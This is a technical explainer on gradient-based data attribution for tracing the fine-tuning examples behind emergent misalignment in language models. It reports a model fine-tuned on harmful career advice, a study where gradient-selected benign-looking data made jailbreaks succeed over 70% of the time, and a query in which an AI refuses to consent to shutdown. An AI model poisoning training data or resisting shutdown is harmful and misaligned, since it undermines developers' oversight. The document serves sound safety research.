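# Gradient-based data attribution for finding training examples that cause unwanted behaviour

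## What it means for a training example to cause a behaviour

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a trained model's behaviour. Researchers use it to find mislabelled data, study memorisation and select training data. In AI safety, developers mainly use it to find the examples that led a language model to pick up an unwanted behaviour. Gradient-based methods compare how training on each example changes the model's parameters with the change that would make the unwanted behaviour more likely.

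Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 bad answers to questions about careers. One answer tells a digital strategist to avoid courses and post on social media at random. Another tells a customer service worker to explain a gap in her CV by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers on topics far from careers. On 44 test questions, including how to put out a pan of burning oil and what the model would do as ruler of the world, about 45% of its answers counted as misaligned, against fewer than 5% before fine-tuning. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, in models that had learned to write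 insecure code. A developer who wants to fix such a model without throwing away the whole dataset needs to know which answers to remove.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the model here has about seven billion of them. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model does on an example. For a language model, it is high when the model gives the words of the example answer a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters at some point in training, and the final checkpoint is the finished model.

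The career-advice model was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers instead. Its loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A "training example" in DPO is therefore a pair, and a pair that looks harmless can do damage if the wrong answer is labelled "preferred". Paulo and colleagues also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. This suits attribution because the gradients need to cover only the added parameters. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind an open-source attribution library, reports a saving of orders of magnitude per example.

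### The counterfactual

To blame one of the 5,900 answers for the harm is to make a claim about a model that nobody has trained, the one that would have come out if that answer had not been there. Write $D$ for the training set, $z$ for one example in it, and $B(D)$ for some measure of the behaviour in a model trained on $D$, such as its share of harmful answers. The effect of $z$ is then

$$B(D) - B(D \setminus \{z\}),$$

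which is positive when the example promotes the behaviour. This is the leave-one-out effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace it to diagnostics for regression models that Cook and Weisberg published in 1982. They write it with the loss on a test output in place of $B$ and so subtract the other way round: if the loss on a harmful output goes up once the example is gone, the example was promoting that output. The leave-$k$-out effect has the same form, with a group of $k$ examples in place of $z$.

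Removing examples one at a time can give a very different result from removing them as a group. Suppose two answers in the dataset are near copies, and either one is enough to teach the model an unwanted behaviour. Each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing both eliminates the behaviour. The career-advice data look similar. When Paulo and colleagues removed a random fifth of the answers, 1,180 of them, the rate of misaligned answers barely changed, so removing any single answer would almost certainly have no measurable effect. That does not mean that none of the answers contributed to the harm. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that, in general, related examples tend to have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

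The developer wants to know about groups of examples, but there are too many groups to test. Each of $N$ examples can be in or out, which makes $2^N$ possible training sets; for 5,900 answers that number has 1,777 digits. Quirke and colleagues note that an exact solution to the attribution problem, by which they mean the Shapley value, would need all of them. The Shapley value averages the difference an example makes over every subset it could join. Leave-one-out needs only $N+1$ training runs, 5,901 here, but removing every pair takes about 17.4 million. Training is also noisy, since the order of the examples and the random starting values change the result from run to run. Paulo and colleagues trained twelve times for every filtered dataset they tested. By the scaling that Hammoudeh and Lowd give, halving the error in one example's estimated effect takes about four times as many runs.

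Practical methods therefore estimate each example's effect without retraining and assume that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of the individual effects. Quirke and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. The near copies show that it can fail, and only experiments can show how often it fails badly enough to matter.

"Trained without the example" also leaves several choices unspecified. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an influence score depends on the measure of behaviour, the change to the data (deleting an example or only giving it a little more weight) and the process that turns changed data into a changed model (full retraining or a single further step). They tested this on a simple classifier of clothing images, small enough to compute the effects accurately instead of estimating them. Changing one choice at a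 time could change how the examples ranked. The ranking by effect of a single training step was almost unrelated to the ranking by the tiny re-optimisation that influence functions describe. Two methods can therefore disagree even when both are computed correctly.

Someone who has only downloaded the finished model and cannot rerun its training has to ask a different question. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue that such a person can ask only how sensitive the model is to an example now, not how much the example contributed. Their gold standard is to train the finished model further, with and without the example, and compare the results. They show that several gradient methods approximate this further training, and argue that the methods are better suited to it than to retraining from scratch. This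 is in slight tension with the experiments on emergent misalignment, in which Paulo and colleagues computed scores at the final checkpoint and then judged them by retraining.

The estimates come from robust statistics, where Hampel's 1974 work on influence functions described how a result shifts when one data point gets slightly more weight. Koh and Liang applied the idea to deep learning in 2017. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, dropped the correction for curvature and added up gradient comparisons over several checkpoints. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters; the largest earlier application had been to vision models with 300 million. They warned that influence functions had matched the retraining counterfactual poorly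 for neural networks.

### The usual procedure

Work on unwanted behaviour mostly follows the same four steps.

1. Specify the behaviour as a query, meaning an output or set of outputs that stands for it. Where no ready-made harmful output exists, Quirke and colleagues suggest sampling several answers to prompts that tend to bring the behaviour out and having an LLM judge (a language model with a written rubric) grade each one. Paulo and colleagues did this with ten answers to each of their 44 questions, on a scale from 0 to 9.
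2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the query, and the gradient of the loss on every training example. This is where most of the cost lies, and the common shortcuts are to compress the gradients or to compute them for only part of the network. With both, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, got through 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors.
3. Turn each pair of gradients into a score, and rank the training examples by it. GradCos scores an example by how closely its gradient points in the direction of the query's. Influence functions with EK-FAC also correct for the curvature of the loss, using a compact approximation. A positive score means that training on the example makes the unwanted behaviour more likely.
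4. Remove the top of the ranking, or rewrite those examples or give them less weight. Then train again from the same starting point and measure the behaviour.

The top-ranked examples in such a ranking need not resemble the query in wording. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) explicitly states that the aim is to find causal influence, not shared vocabulary. For example, Grosse and colleagues used as a query a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the highest-ranked training passages shared only words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer, facing separation from its crew, pleads with them to stay.

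### Two tests of success

A ranking can be good in two senses, and each has its own test. The first is detection, which the experimenter tests by planting or labelling bad examples in the data and checking whether they rank highest. This takes little compute because it needs only one set of scores and no retraining.

Precision is the share of bad examples among those above a cutoff in the ranking. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Reddy and colleagues scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of closely matched secure code against harmful answers to non-coding questions, and got an AUC of 0.604 with a Qwen model and 0.865 with a Mistral model.

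AUC can make a method look better than it is when bad examples are rare. If 100 of 10,000 examples are bad and a ranking places 90 of them in its top 500, the AUC is at least 0.86, however the remaining examples are ranked. But precision in the top 500 is only 18%, so a developer who deletes all 500 loses 410 good examples along with the 90 bad ones. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is more sensitive to these false positives. It averages precision as the cutoff moves down the list and recall (the share of all bad examples found so far) rises towards one. A random ranking of these data gets an AUPRC of about 0.01 and an AUC of about 0.5.

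The second test, filter-and-retrain, is to carry out step four and check whether the behaviour weakens more than it does after removing the same number of examples at random. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a small version. It corrupts facts in the training data, for instance by swapping Italy for Canada, then removes the ten highest-ranked examples for each corrupted entity, retrains, and counts how often the model still gives the false answer. The random control matters because removing examples also shortens the training run. Paulo and colleagues also repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant, which made almost no difference. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), another attribution library, divides the field's metrics in much the same way, into those that measure agreement with retraining and those that measure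 usefulness in tasks such as finding wrong labels.

Filter-and-retrain tests the counterfactual, and detection is at best a proxy for that test. Paulo and colleagues found a case where the two disagree. They trained a model on an equal mix of good and bad advice and compared EK-FAC with WildGuard, a ready-made classifier of harmful text that doesn't use the model's gradients. WildGuard distinguished bad advice from good with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. But when they removed the top 20% of examples by each ranking and retrained, the model filtered with EK-FAC was slightly less misaligned, even though WildGuard had removed more of the bad advice. The margin is too small to justify preferring EK-FAC, but WildGuard lacked the clear advantage one would expect from the detection scores.

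The most likely reason is that some bad examples harm the model more than others. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) observed this in other fine-tuning data, where some examples within one harmful category produced a more misaligned model than others. A detector gets the same credit for finding any bad example, however much harm that example does. A detector with perfect precision can also miss enough bad examples for the model to learn the behaviour anyway. Detection is meaningless in the original career-advice data because every answer has the same label.

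The opposite failure, where a method does poorly on detection but well on retraining, can happen when the examples that cause the damage look harmless. Reddy and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues used gradients to select 100 examples from ordinary instruction data. None contained harmful content, and lists and maths questions were over-represented. After fine-tuning on these examples, attempts to get harmful output from the model succeeded over 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. An evaluation based on labels for harmful content would count all 100 selected examples as false positives.

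## GradCos: comparing gradients by their direction

Turning a pair of gradients into a score starts from a calculation about one step of training. Write $L(q)$ for the loss on the query, $g_q$ for its gradient, and $g_z$ for the gradient of the loss on a training example $z$. Plain gradient descent on $z$ alone, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the parameters by $-\eta g_z$. If the step is small, the query loss changes by roughly its own gradient times that movement:

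$$\Delta L(q) \approx g_q \cdot (-\eta\, g_z) = -\eta\, (g_q \cdot g_z).$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. A parameter contributes positively when moving it in one direction would lower both losses, and negatively when lowering one would raise the other. If the total is positive, a step on $z$ lowers the loss on the query, making the harmful output more probable. The calculation ignores terms of order $\eta^2$, so it holds only for small steps.

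### TracIn and the final checkpoint

A training run has thousands of steps, and Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add them up. Ideally, one would replay the whole run and record how far the query loss falls each time $z$ comes up. If every step uses a single example, these falls sum, over all the examples, to exactly the total drop in query loss between the start of training and the end. But this would mean choosing the query before training and saving the parameters at every step. TracIn's practical version replaces each fall with the one-step estimate and evaluates it only at $k$ saved checkpoints:

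$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \; g_q(\theta_i)\cdot g_z(\theta_i),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the parameters at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate around that time. The formula also gives a score to an example that was never in the training set, so a developer can use it to screen new data.

The one-step estimate seems sound, at least in small models. On a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual change in loss over individual steps. But the exact accounting doesn't hold in ordinary training. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that nobody trains on one example at a time with plain gradient descent, and that with larger batches there is no obvious way to divide a drop in loss among the examples in the batch. TracIn assigns each example its own dot product divided by the batch size.

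Each extra checkpoint requires computing all the gradients again, so many people use only the last one. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, call this shortcut GradDot. Pruthi and colleagues had warned against it because the gradients are tiny once training has converged, and the scores can be noisy. In their digit classifier, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed with the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did. They also used TracIn to look for wrong labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found more mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks with a later one.

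### Dividing by the lengths

GradCos divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients:

$$\text{GradCos}(z,q) = \frac{g_q \cdot g_z}{\|g_q\|\,\|g_z\|}.$$

The length, or norm, of a gradient is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the dot product by both norms gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which lies between −1 and 1. With only one query, dividing by $\|g_q\|$ changes every score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Dividing by $\|g_z\|$ can change the ranking because this norm differs between training examples. In effect, GradCos estimates how far the query loss would fall if training moved the parameters a fixed distance in the direction of a gradient step on $z$, whereas the plain dot product assumes a fixed learning rate, so the distance varies with $\|g_z\|$.

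Comparing gradients only by direction stops a few examples with very long gradients from filling the top of every ranking. Examples that the model fits badly tend to have long gradients. Long answers also tend to have long gradients if the loss adds up the errors on all the tokens (the word pieces a language model reads and writes), but short ones if it averages them. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) averaged over tokens in *LESS*, a method for choosing useful fine-tuning data, and found that gradients got shorter as answers got longer. The dot product then heavily favoured short examples, and the data it selected trained a markedly worse model, so they switched to the cosine.

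Normalising also discards information. Ordinary training takes a bigger step on an example with a longer gradient, but GradCos scores don't reflect this. The problem is clearest with self-influence, which is an example's score with itself as the query. Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label, trained a network, and ranked the images by self-influence. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, because a mislabelled image is an outlier that strongly affects the parameters. Self-influence at one checkpoint is the squared length of the gradient when computed with a dot product, but with a cosine it is 1 for every example, so it cannot distinguish mislabelled examples from the rest.

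### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has only two parameters, one controlling whether it answers with a list and one controlling whether the content is harmful. The query is a harmful list with gradient (4, 3), which has length 5. The loss adds up over tokens, so longer answers have longer gradients.

| Training example | Gradient | Length | Dot product with query | Cosine with query |
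|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long, benign list | (8, 0) | 8 | 32 | 0.80 |
| B: short, harmful list | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| C: harmful, in another format | (0, 2) | 2 | 6 | 0.60 |

The dot product ranks the benign list A first by a wide margin and the harmful list B last. The cosine ranks B first, but it still ranks A above C, which contains harmful content. A developer who deleted the top two examples would therefore remove A along with B and leave C in the training data.

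*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) derives a variant that normalises more strongly, dividing the dot product by the *square* of the training gradient's length. It estimates how far the query loss falls when training lowers the loss on $z$ by a fixed amount. This variant favours short gradients, just as the dot product favours long ones. Here it gives 0.5 for A, 4.8 for B and 1.5 for C, which looks like the right order, but a brief benign list with gradient (0.5, 0) would score 8, higher than all three.

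The problem comes from the query, whose gradient lies more along the format axis than the content axis, so any example that teaches the model to write lists matches it well. The same thing may have happened in practice when He and colleagues used gradients to pick out examples and got lists and maths questions.

### Where the measure comes from, and how well it did in tests

The usual citation for the measure is *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021), which first appeared at a conference in 2019 and calls the measure a correlation. Charpiat and colleagues had trained a network to align satellite images with maps of buildings. Although the training maps were badly aligned, the network reduced the median error from 18 pixels to 3.5. They attributed this to the network averaging out the noise over inputs that it treats as similar, so they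 needed a way to measure that similarity. They proposed measuring how much a parameter change designed to alter the output for one input would alter the output for another.

However, they used gradients of the network's output and argued against using gradients of the loss. They wrote that when labels are noisy, the loss gradients of a fully trained model point in random directions, because they contain only the noise the model couldn't fit. GradCos as applied to language models still uses loss gradients, because the loss depends on which answer the example teaches. Their objection is another reason to be wary of using the final checkpoint.

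Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, used the label "Grad-Cos" and put the measure through three tests, which they described as minimal requirements:

- *Model randomisation.* Rank the training examples once with the trained model and once with a randomly initialised one. If the two rankings agree, the measure is ignoring the model.
- *Identical class.* The top-ranked training example should belong to the class that the model predicts for the test example. A picture of a dog is a poor explanation for why the model sees a cat.
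- *Identical subclass.* Merge the original classes at random into two big ones and train on those. The top-ranked example should still come from the same original class as the test example.

Hanawa and colleagues ran these tests on six datasets of images, text and tables. GradCos passed the randomisation test, and its average success rate was 0.996 for classes and 0.753 for subclasses. The plain dot product of gradients scored 0.701 and 0.403, and influence functions without normalisation scored 0.372 and 0.309. Comparing last-hidden-layer activations by cosine, which needs no gradients, did better than either, with 0.888 and 0.636. When they looked at why the dot products failed, they found a few training images with very large gradients that ranked first for many test images, whatever the class.

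It is less clear whether these results show that GradCos can find the causes of a behaviour. The class test favours GradCos somewhat, because a loss gradient depends on the label. Hanawa and colleagues show this for logistic regression, where the cosine is the product of one factor for the similarity of the inputs and another for the similarity of the prediction errors, and the error factor is never negative when the labels agree. The subclass result is more impressive, since the error factor alone did no better than chance on that test. But both tests reward a method for returning examples that a person would find similar to the query. Neither test involves removing training examples and retraining the model, and the models were small classifiers. Bacha and George cite the three tests as their main reason for choosing GradCos, which makes sense because they want to explain image classifiers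 to people, but a developer looking for the source of a harmful behaviour needs other evidence.

Isonuma and Titov provide limited direct evidence for normalising gradients. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on a mix of four small synthetic datasets, which covered every combination of same or different task and same or different answer format relative to the test. They then retrained without each dataset in turn and measured the effect on the test task. They ran this experiment on two sets of tasks. In both, GradCos ranked the four datasets in the same order as retraining did, and GradDot got the order wrong. In one set, GradDot scored the dataset with the right task and format slightly below the one with neither. The experiments covered only eight datasets of 256 examples each and did not test how well either method ranks individual examples.

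### Allowing for the Adam optimiser

The one-step calculation assumed plain gradient descent, but language models usually train with the Adam optimiser. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and it moves the parameter in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$. A parameter whose gradients have usually been large therefore moves less than it would under plain gradient descent. This changes the overall direction of the step, so a cosine between raw gradients does not reflect the step that training actually took.

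Xia and colleagues correct for this. The first-order formula multiplies the query gradient by whatever movement the parameters make, so LESS keeps $g_q$ as it is and replaces $g_z$ with $\Gamma(z)$, the update that Adam would make if $z$ came next:

$$\text{LESS}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar\eta_i \,\cos\big(g_q(\theta_i),\, \Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big).$$

Here $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in the $i$-th pass over the data. The running averages depend on earlier training, so Xia and colleagues first do a short warm-up run of four passes over a random 5% of the data, saving a checkpoint after each pass. Explaining an existing model requires the optimiser's saved state as well as the parameters, and published models often come without that state.

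LESS selects the 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples that would most improve a model on a given benchmark. This is the reverse of finding harmful data, but the results help show which checkpoints to use. For Llama 2 7B, training on a random 5% gave an average of 46.0 over three benchmarks. Selecting the data with LESS raised this to 49.3 with all four checkpoints and to 47.8 with only one. With gradients from the original model, without any warm-up, the average was 46.2, hardly better than random. Part of that drop may be due to losing the Adam correction, because no optimiser state was available for the original model and plain gradients were used instead.

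Modelling the optimiser more accurately doesn't necessarily make harmful examples easier to find. If gradients in the two-parameter model have typically been four times as large on the format axis as on the content axis, Adam shrinks the format part of each update by a factor of four relative to the content part, ignoring the averaging over recent steps. A's update becomes (2, 0), B's becomes (0.15, 0.8), and C's stays at (0, 2). The cosines with the query are now 0.80, 0.74 and 0.60, so A, the benign list, ranks first again. For updates of equal length, this correctly estimates the effect on the query loss, which depends heavily on format.

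### Making the gradients small enough to store

In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) needed 4.7 GB for the gradient of a single example in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. At 4.7 GB each, gradients for the 5,900 career-advice answers would take up about 28 terabytes, and OLMo 3 7B is roughly six times larger than that model.

The easiest way to shrink the gradient is to compute it for only the LoRA parameters. Xia and colleagues report that this cuts the gradient to less than 2% of the model's size for Llama 2 7B. If the model was fine-tuned without LoRA, these gradients are only a proxy for the gradients of the parameters that were trained.

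Random projection then compresses what is left. It multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which has $d$ rows and entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$, so each gradient becomes $d$ numbers. The dot product of two compressed gradients equals the original dot product on average, because the products of entries for different parameters have random signs and average to zero. The typical error in a cosine is around $1/\sqrt{d}$ however many parameters the model has, which is about 0.03 for $d = 1{,}024$ and 0.011 for $d = 8{,}192$. This is much smaller than the gap between 0.96 and 0.80 in the table, but it could reverse the order of two examples whose cosines differ by 0.005.

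Xia and colleagues projected the gradients to 8,192 dimensions. They also tried 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. Every size beat random selection, and larger sizes did better. At 8,192 dimensions, the compressed gradients of all 270,000 examples at four checkpoints took up 17.7 GB. Computing them took 48 hours on one A100 processor. Scoring all the examples against a new query then took less than a minute. For an image classifier, Pruthi and colleagues projected the gradients of the last layer to 1,472 dimensions.

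A dense random matrix is slow to apply because it requires $d$ multiplications per parameter. For 1.2 billion parameters and $d = 8{,}192$, that is about ten trillion multiplications per example. CountSketch is faster. It assigns each gradient entry at random to one of $d$ buckets, flips its sign at random, and sums each bucket. This processes each entry only once, and the error is again of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. Pruthi and colleagues describe another shortcut for fully connected layers. For a single input, the gradient of the layer's weight matrix is the product of two much shorter vectors, the input to the layer and the error signal coming back from its output. The two vectors can be projected separately with small matrices, without building the full gradient. In a language model, the gradient of an answer is a sum of such products, one for each token.

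Instead of compressing the whole gradient, one can keep some layers and drop the rest. People often choose the layers by habit, and Hinterleitner and colleagues tested this choice. They took 988 pairs of prompts and answers from the fine-tuning data of their 1.2-billion-parameter model and had another language model paraphrase each pair. Then they checked whether the paraphrase's gradient had a higher cosine similarity with the original's gradient than with those of any of four other examples that used similar words. With the full gradient, it did 99.3% of the time. In a harder version, they paraphrased only the prompt and let the fine-tuned model write its own answer. Accuracy with the full gradient was then 21.8%, compared with 20% for guessing. Using only a small set of weight matrices, picked one at a time for their accuracy on this task, raised it to about 36%.

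Random projection best reproduced the cosines of the full gradient. With 1% as many dimensions as the model has parameters, the match was above 0.999 on the paraphrases. But a method that closely reproduces the full gradient also has its weaknesses, including the near-chance result in the harder version. Selecting layers was also much faster in this experiment, taking about 4 hours, while random projection took more than 900.

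Neither comparison is conclusive. The 36% is probably too favourable, because Hinterleitner and colleagues chose the matrices using the same accuracy scores that they then reported. And 1% of 1.2 billion is 12 million dimensions, well over a thousand times as many as LESS uses, so the 900 hours are a poor guide to how long projection takes in normal use. It is also unclear whether the original example should have the most influence on an answer that the model wrote itself.

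The 21.8% is still worrying, because the queries in work on unwanted behaviour are usually outputs of the model under study. There is reason to expect weak signals from these outputs, because when answers to a prompt are sampled from the model's own probabilities and the loss is summed over tokens, the gradients average to exactly zero over all possible answers. The gradient from a single sampled answer is therefore largely noise, and averaging over more unfiltered samples only brings the result closer to zero. Keeping only the harmful answers gives the average a direction.

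## Contrastive variants: separating the unwanted part of an output from the rest

A harmful answer about a pan of burning oil and a safe one are both about kitchens and in fluent English, and both may be numbered lists of about the same length. The gradient of the harmful answer reflects these shared features, because making that answer more probable also makes the model more likely to write English, discuss kitchens and number its points. A training example that teaches any of these things can get a positive score. In the two-parameter example, this is how the benign list A ranked above the harmful example C.

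The shared features can easily outweigh the content. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) wrote the answers to five question-answering benchmarks in seven formats, including true/false, a choice of letters, and JSON. They compared gradients across the resulting datasets, correcting for how noisy each one was. Different benchmarks with the same answer format had an average cosine similarity of around 0.4, while the same questions with different answer formats had a similarity of around zero. Most of these answers were only a letter or a word, so the effect may well be weaker for paragraphs of advice.

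*How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) splits an example's gradient into a shared part, a content part, a format part and a term for the interaction between format and content. If this split is roughly right, subtracting the gradient of a second output with the same shared and format parts can remove much of what is irrelevant.

### Subtracting an acceptable answer

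Take an unwanted answer $b$ and an acceptable answer $a$ to the same prompt. The contrastive query gradient is

$$g_c = g_b - g_a.$$

When the loss sums over tokens, $L(b) - L(a)$ is the log of the ratio of the acceptable answer's probability to the unwanted answer's, and $g_c$ is its gradient. A small training step on $z$ changes this quantity by about $-\eta\,(g_c \cdot g_z)$, so a positive score means that training on $z$ shifts the odds towards the unwanted answer. An example that makes both answers more probable by the same factor scores zero, even if it greatly helps the model write lists.

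In the two-parameter model, the harmful list had gradient (4, 3), with format on the first axis and harmful content on the second. Suppose an acceptable list answering the same prompt has gradient (4, −1). Subtracting this from the harmful list's gradient gives (0, 4), which has no format component.

| Training example | Cosine with the harmful answer | Cosine with the contrastive query | Difference of the two answers' cosines |
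|---|---|---|---|
| A: long, benign list | 0.80 | 0 | −0.17 |
| B: short, harmful list | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| C: harmful, in another format | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

A developer who deletes the top two examples now removes B and C and keeps A. Real gradients won't cancel this neatly. Even if the two answers have the same format, the interaction term remains after the subtraction. If training on harmful lists changes some parameters that training on harmful prose does not, harmful lists will still score higher than harmful prose when the query is built from lists.

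### Subtracting gradients or subtracting scores

The last column of the table comes from a slightly different calculation. Instead of subtracting the gradients and then comparing, one can score each training example against both answers and subtract the scores. For dot products this makes no difference, because

$$g_z \cdot (g_b - g_a) = g_z \cdot g_b - g_z \cdot g_a.$$

Example A, for instance, has a dot product of 32 with both answers, so it gets zero either way.

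For cosines it does make a difference. Subtracting cosines is equivalent to scaling both answers' gradients to length 1 before taking the difference. The harmful answer becomes (0.8, 0.6) and the acceptable one becomes about (0.97, −0.24). Their format components, which were both 4, are no longer equal, so the subtraction leaves −0.17 on the format axis and every list gets a small penalty. That causes no problem in this example, but the leftover can also be positive. With an acceptable gradient of (4, −4), it would be +0.09, and benign lists would score above zero again, even though subtracting the original gradients would still cancel the format component completely.

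Subtracting the gradients works poorly when one is much longer than the other. If the model already gives the acceptable answer with near certainty, that answer's gradient might be only (0.4, −0.1). The difference is then (3.6, 3.1), which keeps most of the format component, and the benign list A gets a cosine of 0.76. The difference of cosines is unaffected because it ignores the lengths. If the two gradients have equal length, both methods give the same ranking, so it makes sense to check the lengths before choosing a method.

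### Comparing an error with its correction

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2023), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, looked for the training data behind false statements in machine-written summaries. They argued that removing the examples that promote an error doesn't guarantee that a text generator will prefer the correct output, because the probability can move to countless other outputs. This problem doesn't arise in a classifier with two classes, where lowering the probability of one class raises that of the other. They therefore contrasted each error with a human correction that changed as little of the text as possible.

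Ladhak and colleagues' method avoids computing a gradient for every training example. It trains one copy of the model for a few gradient steps to make the errors more likely, and another copy to make the corrections more likely. Each training example's score is its loss under the second copy minus its loss under the first. If each copy takes a single small step, this equals $\eta\, g_z \cdot (g_b - g_a)$ to first order, which is again the contrastive dot product. They then trained a text classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, and used it to rank the whole dataset.

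They tested detection by planting four kinds of error in a set of news summaries. One error replaced "England" with "China" in some of the summaries of articles about England. Each error affected between 0.35% and 1.2% of the data. With five wrong summaries per error as queries, the method reached a mean AUPRC of 0.93, compared with 0.03 for TracIn and 0.13 for BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that scores texts by the words they share with a query. For one of the errors, they also tested the method with parts removed. AUPRC was 0.96 for the full method, 0.86 without the classifier, and 0.18 without, it seems, either the classifier or the contrast. Adding both to TracIn raised its AUPRC from 0.02 to 0.87.

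This test suits contrast unusually well because the correction differs from the error in a single name and all the planted examples contain the same substitution. Real errors are less uniform, and the gains on them were smaller but still large. Ladhak and colleagues trained a summarisation model on *New York Times* articles, and 18.05% of its summaries named a person who did not appear in the article. They corrected 20 of these summaries by hand and used them as queries. The rate fell to 11.90% when they removed the top 20,000 training examples and retrained, and to 5.24% when they removed 50,000. Removing the roughly 23,000 examples that an automatic name checker flagged lowered the rate to 7.14%.

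The main comparison has no control that removes random examples, but removing 50,000 examples chosen by TracIn left the rate at 17.86%, so a smaller dataset alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Summary quality fell modestly, with a standard measure of overlap with the reference summaries dropping from 44.5 to 42.5. On another task, writing restaurant descriptions from structured data, five corrected errors were enough to reduce the error rate by 55%, compared with 16% for TracIn. All these results include the classifier and the loss-difference score, so they are weaker evidence of how well a contrastive gradient works by itself.

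### Weighting many sampled answers

A hand-edited correction works well for a wrong name, but it is harder to say what the minimal correction of a manipulative answer about someone's marriage would be. Paulo and colleagues let the model supply the acceptable answers. For each question, they took the ten answers that the LLM judge had scored and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was from the average for that question. With $s_i$ for the alignment score of answer $i$, $\bar s$ for the average and $g_i$ for the gradient, the query gradient for one question is

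$$g_q = \sum_i (\bar s - s_i)\, g_i.$$

Suppose three answers score 1, 8 and 9, where 9 is fully aligned. Subtracting each score from the average of 6 gives a weight of +5 for the harmful answer and weights of −2 and −3 for the other two. The weights always add up to zero, so anything that contributes equally to all three gradients cancels out. With only two answers, the formula gives $g_b - g_a$ multiplied by half the gap between their scores, so the basic contrast is a special case.

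Paulo and colleagues borrowed the weighting from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards each answer relative to the others in its group. They wanted the query to track misalignment instead of features that all the answers share, such as giving advice or being in English.

As in reinforcement learning, if the answers are sampled from the model's own probabilities and the loss sums over tokens, $g_q$ is on average proportional to the gradient of the expected alignment score. A positive dot product then means that a small training step on the example lowers the average alignment score on these questions. This effect is much closer to what a developer wants to know than a change in the odds between two particular texts.

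Under those conditions, the gradients of a model's own answers average to zero, so with enough samples the common features would drop out even without centring the scores. Centring then mainly reduces noise. It matters more when the loss averages over tokens, or when the answers come from another model whose style would otherwise end up in the query.

### Preference pairs in DPO

Contrast can also come from the training data. In DPO, each example pairs a preferred answer $w$ with a rejected answer $l$. The loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and

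$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before DPO, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The reference terms don't depend on the parameters being trained, so they affect the gradient only through $m$:

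$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_w - g_l),$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the ordinary loss gradients of the two answers. Topic and format largely cancel if the two answers share them.

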